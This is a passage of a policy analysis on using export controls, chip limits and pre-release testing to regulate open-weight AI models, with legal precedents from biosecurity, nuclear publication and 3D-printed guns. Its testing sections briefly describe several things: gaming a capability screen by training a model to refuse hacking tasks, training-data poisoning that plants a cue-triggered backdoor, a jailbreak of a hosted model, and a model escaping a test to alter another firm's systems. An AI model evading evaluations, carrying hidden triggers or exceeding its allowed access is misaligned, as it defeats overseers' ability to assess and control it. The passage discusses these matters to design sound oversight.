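Fouchier at first refused to apply for the licence, although a deliberate violation carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a €78,000 fine. On 23 April officials met thirty experts, including the researchers and representatives of *Science*, according to a letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012). Fouchier then applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

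The medical centre challenged the requirement in court anyway. Fouchier's lawyer argued that the methods were already well known and that the work was basic research. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's priority was to stop the spread of weapons. The court found that although the individual methods might be public, the study had identified the particular genetic changes that made the virus spread between mammals. It also considered an airborne virus a practical goal and held that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic.

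An appeals court in Amsterdam set this ruling aside in mid-2015 without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence, because he had already applied for and received one and had nothing to gain from a decision. That October, Schippers (2015) maintained in her answers to parliament, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, that the export-control system remained intact and that researchers had to check before publication whether they needed a licence, though no final court ruling supported her position.

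The courts also left open whether a scientist could avoid the requirement by publishing inside the EU. In Arms Control Law's interview *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the Dutch biosecurity specialist Koos van der Bruggen said that a paper in a Dutch journal should formally need no licence, but that one might still be required because the paper could spread around the world within minutes. The regulation's definition of an export also suggests that a licence might be needed, since it includes making technology available electronically to people outside the EU, which would seem to cover an open website.

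Since the Dutch government granted the licence, nobody knows whether a refusal would have kept the method secret. Fouchier had already described his first results at a conference in Malta, though without the full method. Once *Science* published the paper, its contents were in the public domain, and the government could no longer control them under export law.

### Prior restraint and the hydrogen-bomb article

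American export rules would probably not have restricted Fouchier's submission, but the US government can try to stop a publication under other laws. Such attempts face the First Amendment's strong presumption against prior restraint, which applies to court orders against printing an article as well as to licensing schemes like the one in Bernstein's encryption case. Courts are more willing to accept punishment after publication, partly because the public has by then heard the speech and a jury can judge it.

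The presumption has exceptions. In 1931 the Supreme Court suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from revealing when troopships would sail in wartime. But in 1971 it let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

Eight years later, the magazine *The Progressive* prepared an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. The government learned of the article when George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, passed on his review copy. The magazine then sent the Department of Energy a draft to check for accuracy.

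The government's legal basis was the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen who has never seen a secret document. The Act also allows courts to forbid disclosure. Morland's article could therefore be restricted without being formally classified. Section 734.7 did not apply because the dispute did not involve dual-use export rules.

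Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, temporarily blocked publication of the article on 9 March 1979 and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article was not a guide to building a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical and no specific law had authorised an injunction in that case.

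While the magazine appealed, other people assembled much of the same information. One of them, Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described similar details in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order barring a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing the letter, but the *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day because the information it wanted to protect was now public.

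*The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. Some disclosures were still crimes under the Atomic Energy Act, but prosecutors charged no one, and a conviction could not have made the information secret again. The appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the injunction had been constitutional.

The restraint held for just over six months. It failed partly because an injunction binds only the parties and people acting with them, and anyone with enough patience could reconstruct the underlying ideas. An order against publishing a model's weights might hold for longer, since nobody can reconstruct weights from library books. But the order would become pointless if another developer released an equally capable model.

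### Files that print guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, tested what counts as published and whether the government can stop publication. In May 2013 its founder, Cody Wilson, posted online the files for the Liberator, a pistol that could be made largely with a 3D printer. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company to take the files down while it decided whether they needed a licence.

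The department had jurisdiction because most guns were then on the US Munitions List, and the department's rules also covered technical data about them. Those rules had their own exclusion for information in the public domain, but the department did not accept that a company could use the exclusion by posting controlled data without permission, and it treated the posting as an unlicensed export. Defense Distributed complied, but by then copies were on file-sharing sites around the world.

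The company sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the requirement was a prior restraint. A trial judge refused to suspend the requirement, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision by two votes to one in 2016. The majority reasoned that if the company won later, it would have suffered only a delay, but files posted under a temporary order would stay online permanently even if the government won. It did not decide whether the files were protected speech. The dissenting judge thought the majority had given too little weight to the danger of prior restraint. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018.

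The government reversed its position in a settlement that June, agreeing to let the company publish and to pay nearly $40,000 of its costs. The company posted the files again on 27 July. A group of states sued to stop the release, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the government's permission. Wilson took the files down, then began selling copies by mail to buyers inside the United States, which did not involve an export. In November 2019 the judge struck down the permission because the State Department had not adequately explained why it no longer considered the files dangerous.

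Meanwhile, the government was moving most civilian guns from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Under the ordinary definition in section 734.7, the files would have left export control as soon as someone posted them. The Commerce Department therefore added paragraph (c) in January 2020. A different federal judge in Seattle blocked the transfer of the files, but in April 2021 an appeals court overruled him because Congress had barred courts from reviewing that kind of decision. The transfer and paragraph (c) took effect for the files the following month.

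Paragraph (c) applies only to software or technology that someone makes available on the internet in an electronic format "ready for insertion" into a machine that can produce a gun or its frame or receiver (the central part that holds the mechanism). It therefore does not cover a printed description of the gun or an essay on how the gun works.

Even so, it can be hard to distinguish a design from a finished instruction. The paragraph names two formats, G-code and AMF. G-code lists movements for a machine to make, but AMF describes an object's shape, which other software must convert into movements before a printer can use it. A design in another format that needs one more conversion could do as much harm, and its publisher could argue that it was not ready for insertion.

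The rule removes the exclusion, so ordinary licensing rules apply to the posting, but it does not prohibit publication outright. A publisher can distribute the files inside the United States if it keeps them from reaching foreigners. The government can penalise a company that posts them worldwide without a licence, but it cannot recover the Liberator files that people have been sharing since 2013.

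### What this means for model weights

The Commerce Department could add a similar paragraph for model weights. Its 2025 control on model weights did not cover published ones, but that was a policy decision, and the department has already made the opposite decision for encryption and gun files.

Suppose a new paragraph in the export rules kept the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP under export control even after publication. Developer C, the invented chip company whose model used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need a licence before posting the weights on an open website, because people in any country could download them. The government could refuse the licence until C had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Export law would then impose a testing duty on open-weight developers without a separate testing statute. The duty would not cover Developer B's model, which used 8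 × 10²⁵ FLOP and so falls below the threshold.

C could avoid the licence by releasing the weights only to Americans whose identity and location it had checked. This would preserve many of the domestic benefits of open weights, but any recipient could illegally upload the files to a foreign site, making the capability available everywhere.

Controlling the weights after release would be even harder. American export rules generally follow American products abroad, so a French university that passed C's weights to a colleague in India might need permission from Washington. Enforcing this against everyone who holds a popular model would be impossible. The rule would also not cover most foreign models, since a Chinese company that posts its weights from China is not exporting them from the United States. The rule would therefore be useful almost exclusively before the weights are first uploaded.

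The constitutional objection is also strongest there. The encryption cases did not settle whether weights are protected speech, but if they are, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint. The government would also have a weaker case than it had against *The Progressive*, because Warren had a specific article and sworn statements about its dangers, whereas a rule based on training compute would cover every large model, including harmless ones. A court would probably find it easier to uphold a rule limited to models that had shown a dangerous capability in a test. Someone would then have to test each model to find out whether it needed a licence.

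A licensing rule for model weights could also be vulnerable because of its procedure. In Bernstein's case, the lack of a firm deadline and of an appeal to a court counted against the licensing scheme. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's licensing decisions from most court review, although a developer could still bring a constitutional claim. A rule for weights would be safer from legal challenge if it included a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal them in court.

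European governments might not need to amend the public-domain exclusion. If the EU put certain model weights on its control list, governments could follow the Dutch reading and treat the first upload as an export of something not yet in the public domain. But no appeals court has confirmed that reading, and a developer might contest it before publishing, which Fouchier did not do.

An ordinary export licence also makes officials choose between full publication and censorship. Enemark criticises the European system for giving the Dutch government only these two options for the paper, and proposes a permit to send sensitive findings to a list of named scientists who need them. The staged release of GLM-5.3 was similar in that the model went first to vetted security partners. A permit of this kind for model weights would give outsiders time to test a model and prepare defences, provided no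 recipient leaked it.

The Dutch government came to see the licence as a poor instrument because it came into play only when the research was finished. Ministers acknowledged this in a letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015), along with the fact that the licence was the only legal means of preventing publication. They rejected a proposal from the Dutch academy of sciences for a new advisory committee, but agreed that researchers should be able to get an early risk assessment from their own institutions or the Foreign Ministry. An AI developer would have the same reason to ask early, since it might already have spent $100 million on training by the time it applied for a licence to publish.

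## Export controls on computers, chips and model weights

Export licences work better for machines than for publications. The United States has restricted foreign sales of powerful computers since the Cold War, and of the chips used to train and run AI models since October 2022. Open-weight models need those chips too, so a government that cannot recall published weights may still be able to limit the hardware used to run them.

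### Why machines are easier to control than files

Few companies can make the most powerful computers. *Export Controls*, a 1998 study by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that subsidiaries of American manufacturers dominated the overseas market and competed globally with three Japanese companies. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar export controls. Even fewer companies supply AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them.

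An eight-chip AI server also weighs more than 100 kilograms and has to pass through freight companies and customs, where an official can stop it. A buyer cannot make more chips by copying the ones it has. Anyone who wants a thousand chips also needs a building and a large power supply, so an exporter can usually find out who the buyer is, even if the buyer lies about its plans.

A downloadable model has none of these properties. Only a few developers can train a frontier model, but anyone who downloads the weights can supply them to others. Copies cross borders without passing through customs, nobody can count them, and people can share them anonymously. Unlike a smuggled server, a single leaked copy can supply everyone who wants the model.

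Even with hardware, officials can check a computer's location more easily than its use. GAO found that government visits to foreign buyers verified where a computer was but not how it was used.

### The computer tiers of the 1990s

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the US government sorted countries into four tiers in January 1996 to determine which computers they could buy without a licence. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, had no limit. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

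The unit was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which exporters calculated from a computer's design. In tier 3 the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The government then raised the limits five times in three years:

| Date of change | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
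| August 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 |

The tier 3 limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. According to the Federal Register (2000), the administration promised in July 1999 to review its policy every six months to keep up with faster processors. In August 2000, it gave military and civilian buyers in tier 3 the same limit. Five months later, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) merged tier 2 into tier 1.

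The spread of ordinary computers led to these changes. According to IT World Canada, officials expected before the 2002 increase that systems with up to 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be on sale in large numbers within months, and thought that other countries would sell them if American companies could not. Since 1998, Congress had required the President to justify each increase by examining foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis because the President's report had concentrated on how easily buyers could get such computers.

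### The Power Mac G4

Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for homes and design studios, on 31 August 1999. The 450-megahertz version was rated at 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie, above the 2,000 limit for military buyers in tier 3 countries.

Apple's Steve Jobs announced that the US government had classed the Power Mac G4 as a supercomputer and prohibited its export to more than 50 countries. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes the television advertisement that followed, in which tanks surrounded the computer. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* still calls the restriction a ban.

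That was an exaggeration. Four weeks before the G4 appeared, a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) had raised the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 to 12,300 MTOPS. Apple had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a G4 there, but needed a licence only if the buyer was military or if another department objected within ten days. In January 2000 the military limit and the threshold for advance notice both rose to 6,500 MTOPS, which put the G4 below both.

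The example still shows how quickly the limits became outdated. In early 1996, the government held that foreign armies should not get 2,000 MTOPS of computing power without a licence. Less than four years later, shops were selling more powerful computers to anyone.

### Clusters and the 2006 formula

The government licensed individual machines, but buyers could link them together, and raising the limits did not solve this problem. The ratings of eleven Power Macs added up to more than the August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS, though linked computers lose some of their combined speed. GAO found that people had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, and that one was running at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective.

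Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because operators without commercial software had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. The controls may therefore have made foreign military computing slower and more laborious, but they could not prevent it.

Experts also told GAO that MTOPS had become an invalid measure of newer processors. In April 2006 the United States replaced it with "adjusted peak performance", which the Wassenaar states had agreed on the previous December, as Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains. The new formula counts the calculations that each processor can make per second on 64-bit decimal numbers, multiplies the count by a weight, and adds the results:

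adjusted peak performance = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + …

R is a processor's speed in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which handle long lists of numbers at once in specialised supercomputers, and 0.3 for ordinary ones. The limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", so a computer with ordinary processors needed a licence above 2.5 trillion operations a second. The department's technical advisers wrote a 32-page manual for exporters, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006).

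The limits still became outdated under the new measure. The bureau raised the limit to 1.5 in 2011 and to 12.5 in 2016, nearly 17 times the original figure. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President had again failed to give Congress everything the 1998 law required.

Export-control limits on computers had to rise because they kept being applied to harmless machines. Training-compute limits may instead need to fall as training methods improve. The FRONTIER Act's rule that thresholds may only rise may therefore not suit AI models, although it would have suited computers.

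### How the chip thresholds work

The main measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

If a chip can work with numbers of several bit lengths, the exporter uses the length that gives the highest total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

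A data-centre chip falls under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a company could avoid the strictest control by dividing a powerful design into several small chips and selling them together, much as buyers once linked uncontrolled computers.

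Manufacturers design products around such limits. The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its controlled A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test a year later. Nvidia then made the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below a lower control level of 2,400. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 anyway.

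### Approved, smuggled and rented chips

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, to approved Chinese customers. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set the conditions in January. The buyer must have adequate security procedures, and the sale must not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also check that the chips perform to specification, but nobody has to test the models that the buyer trains on the chips.

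Licensing records that a House committee chairman released on 19 November 2026 show that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, Lau and colleagues report. If each of Tencent's chips sustained the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed for Developer B, together they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 days. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The records are therefore evidence of how much the government was willing to allow, not of how much computing China received.

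No one has published a reliable count of smuggled chips. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of getting restricted chips to China. The case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, and on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List. The list restricts what American suppliers may sell to those companies, and a company can be listed without being convicted.

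Some Chinese companies could rent the use of advanced chips abroad, so they did not need to smuggle any. As exports to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers, which appeared to be legal. An October 2023 rule forbade exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention renting out their computing power. Import figures alone cannot show how many of the chips served Chinese customers, how many went on to China illegally and how many did neither.

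### The rule on remote access

The Commerce Department released an interim rule on rented computing on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

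A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work as a unit.

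The rule also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company above the limit, the operator must get a licence for the change, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers must ask about the data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

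Twelve million TPP corresponds to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At B's rate, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a Chinese company cannot train a model above the American threshold on that many rented chips. But the same chips could train a model with as much compute as Kimi K2, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in under four months. A company needs far fewer chips to run a published model for its own staff.

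Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence is also required when customers use remote access to train or supply models for the restricted companies. If publishing a model counted as supplying it to everyone, a data centre abroad might need a licence to train any large open-weight model, because Chinese companies could download it. A sensible reading would limit the rule to models that a developer supplies to particular customers.

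The department's legal authority over remote access to chips is uncertain. It used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this support suggests that the department thought it lacked that authority. The department now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered such rentals, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

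### The control on model weights

The same interim rule formally removed the only American export control written for model weights. The outgoing Biden administration had created it in January 2025 as part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The control, classified as ECCN 4E091, applied to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

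The rule did not apply to published weights, which are generally outside American export controls. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, which a foreign buyer could download instead. In January 2025 no known open-weight model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so at that point that fixed threshold determined what needed a licence.

The exemptions created an incentive to publish. Suppose Developer A, the closed laboratory from the earlier example, had wanted to sell an Indian bank a copy of its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model to run on the bank's own machines. A would have needed a licence. If A had instead put the weights on a public website, no licence would have been needed, and the bank could have downloaded them, as could any company in China.

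Acting alone, A would have had only a weak incentive to publish, because it would have given away a product worth billions. A company such as Developer C would have had a stronger one, because it could recover the loss by selling chips. Each time C published a better model, every weaker closed model would also have become exempt from the control. The developer most willing to publish would thus have determined how much the government could restrict, without anyone having to test what the published model could do.

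Nobody knows whether a developer would have responded this way. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the November 2026 rule removed it.

### The order on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the government used export controls against a closed model without any rule on model weights. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

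Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which Bloomberg obtained. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter's central demand, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, was that Anthropic get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

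The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that the government acted after Amazon found what officials considered a jailbreak of Fable. Anthropic replied that the technique had produced only routine defensive work. It also said that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws in its tests. Moonshot had published earlier models in the same Kimi series as open weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is correct, the order withdrew a hosted model while the same help remained available elsewhere.

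The letter cited two sources of authority, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence for particular exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners.

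The order also treated using a model through an API as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that export law developed around the transfer of an identifiable item, such as a file, and is poorly suited to a continuously available service. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

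On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited "appropriate safeguards". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. No statute required this testing, and the government had used an export order to obtain the promise. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*,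 the department reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic broke its commitments.

The same order would not have worked on a model with published weights. It took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled every server that ran Fable. If Anthropic had released the weights on 9 June, others could already have copied them by the time the letter arrived three days later.

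### Whether hardware controls can replace testing

One clear advantage of hardware controls over a national testing duty is that they can affect foreign developers. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips at B's rate, more than 40 times the limit in the new rule on remote access. A Chinese laboratory that wants that much computing power has to buy, smuggle or rent it, or wait for Chinese manufacturers to supply it. If the controls slow this down, they may lengthen the lag between closed and open models and give defenders more time.

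Even this advantage depends on enforcement. If Michael Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot is true, the company got Blackwell chips despite the controls. A limit on chips also becomes less effective as training methods improve, unless the government tightens it.

Hardware controls do much less to restrict people who only run a model. The eight-chip server that can hold a trillion-parameter model has about 1% of the TPP allowed under the remote-access rule, and the 43 chips whose memory could hold a thousand agents have less than 6%. The rule also covers only companies with ties to certain countries, so a criminal group in Europe could rent such a server without anyone needing an export licence. Lowering the limit to eight chips would cover a great many hospitals, universities and small firms, as the 2,000 MTOPS limit once covered a desktop computer.

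After a model's weights are published, a hosting company can still refuse a suspicious customer or stop an attack it notices, but not when users own their machines. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, but a chip in an approved location can still be misused, as GAO found with computers in 1998.

Chip records also do not show what a model can do. An official could not have worked out from the number of chips Z.AI used that GLM-5.3 was far better than GLM-5.2 at building working attacks. Chip and rental records could help a government find developers who are training large models, but somebody would still have to test those models before release.

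## Rules that would spare developers but keep the models under test

When a government exempts open-weight developers from a testing duty, it usually decides both who has to do the testing and whether anyone tests the model before the public can download it. It could decide these separately. The American road-safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars itself and publishes the results. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where the government has largely left companies to police themselves.

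A testing duty requires work, money and time from a developer, and a bad result may stop the release. Officials can do the work, cover the expense and keep the wait short, but they cannot remove the risk of a bad result without making the test pointless. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the FRONTIER Act's critics in *AI #179 Part 2*, arguing that no bill can deal with catastrophic risks and also let anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides.

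Six designs would reduce the burden on developers in different ways. For each, it matters whether anyone can act before release becomes irreversible, whether it works on foreign models, whether its tests account for what users gain with more hardware, how much it would cost a small developer, and whether a government could enforce it.

### A capability trigger

A capability trigger is an exemption that ends when a model reaches a stated level of ability. The extension that American officials reportedly planned in August works this way.

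A trigger based on what a model can do would treat similar models alike, however they are released. According to Tech Policy Press, a setup error by the testing company let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet during a cybersecurity test, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. An outright exemption for open-weight developers would excuse that version from testing duties regardless of what it can do.

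Suppose the exemption ends for any model that can finish "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in at least 1% of attempts. Developer B, the invented firm with $30 million of annual revenue and a model just below the American compute threshold, doesn't know whether its model can do that. To find out, it has to run the kind of test it is supposed to be exempt from. If the law doesn't require B to find out, B can keep the exemption indefinitely by not testing, and can truthfully say that it has no evidence of having lost it.

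Lawmakers could use an indicator other than a test to decide when testing is due. Training compute is the usual choice, but it can miss capable models such as Kimi K2. Developers publish coding and reasoning scores to advertise their models, and officials could use those at no extra cost. But developers might stop publishing high scores if they expect those scores to bring new duties.

### Screening tests and their errors

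A better answer to the circular problem is to give every new model above a modest size a cheap test, and to fully assess only the models that do worryingly well. In a cybersecurity test, a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of failing 300 independent attempts in a row. At $46 a run, the price of 100 million tokens with GLM-5.2, the computing for 300 runs would cost B about $13,800, less than 0.05% of its yearly revenue.

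The screen will still flag some tolerable models and miss some dangerous ones. Suppose developers submit 100 open-weight models a year. Five succeed in 1% of attempts, which the government considers dangerous, and the other 95 succeed in 0.1%, which it considers tolerable. If a single success in 300 runs leads to a full assessment, the screen will flag about 29 models a year, of which 25 are false alarms, and miss a dangerous one about every four years. If a full assessment requires two successes, only seven or eight models a year will need one, but the screen will miss about one dangerous model every year.

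If a full set of tests costs $2 million, as assumed earlier, the stricter screen leads to about $59 million of testing a year and the looser one to about $15 million, compared with $200 million for testing all 100 models fully. The looser screen might be acceptable for closed models, but an open release is permanent, which is a reason to accept more false alarms.

A developer who wants to stay exempt could also skew the result deliberately by training the model to refuse hacking tasks, knowing that users will remove the refusals. The screen therefore has to use a version without them. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the company did this before it published its Inkling models. It fine-tuned variants to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

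Hidden behaviour is harder to find. The Manhattan Institute cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data created a "backdoor", a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. A screen without that cue will not reveal the behaviour. In biology, a cheap screen amounts to a set of exam questions, which a model can answer well without being much use in a laboratory.

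Thinking Machines also asked whether Inkling added risk beyond the open-weight models people could already download, a comparison that could serve as a screen. Four outside organisations tested the model before release. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk, but calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make an existing danger easier to exploit. A law that used this comparison would have to name fixed reference models to keep the baseline from rising with every release.

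### Advance notice with a copy of the weights

Programmers who published encryption code only had to email the government by the time the code went online. A stricter version for AI would require B only to send its weights to a public tester 30 days before publication. With its own copy, the tester could remove the model's refusals, retrain it and let it use any number of tokens. British and American testers lacked that freedom with Kimi K3 because they had to access it through Moonshot's service.

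B would do almost no work but would have to wait. It has spent about $110 million on training, so if its investors expect a return of 10% a year, a 30-day delay would cost them about $900,000, roughly 65 times the price of the cyber screen. A two-week review would cost them about $420,000.

The rule also depends on what happens if the tester is late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require US government testers to evaluate frontier models before release. The testers could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only in proportion to the testers' capacity. Without a deadline, though, understaffing could delay B's release indefinitely.

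Advance notice can help even if nobody can stop a model's release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) proposed that companies voluntarily share new models with the government, and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then pay for public bodies and businesses to take precautions. A month's warning would help more against software flaws than against biological weapons.

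A public tester holding unpublished weights would also be a target for thieves. A theft two weeks before release would change little if B published on schedule. But if a bad result persuaded B to keep the model closed, a thief could still make the tester's copy public, so the law should require the tester to delete it.

### Testing at public expense

Public funding would spare developers the cost of testing, but tests before release would still delay them and require their cooperation. The government can test models after release without anyone's cooperation, even Chinese models, but those tests cannot prevent the release. Public testers can repeat the tests each year as hardware gets cheaper and users find better methods, which a developer with a new product to sell has little reason to do.

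Size thresholds would work better for deciding who pays for a test than for deciding whether the test takes place. A company such as Z.AI would pay for its tests, while a university group would be tested for free. Spending on training would be a fairer basis than revenue, because a revenue-based rule would make taxpayers fund tests for companies that have little revenue but whose investors could afford to pay.

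The government could run the tests itself or hire private firms. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing. Such an industry is starting to form, however, and California has just created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Private evaluators who depend on a developer for access and fees are in a weak position, since the developer can restrict their access or stop paying them. Public payment would end their dependence on the developer for fees but not for access.

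### What the public testers can handle

The American tester, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is only $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, implying that the British institute gets roughly $80 million. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

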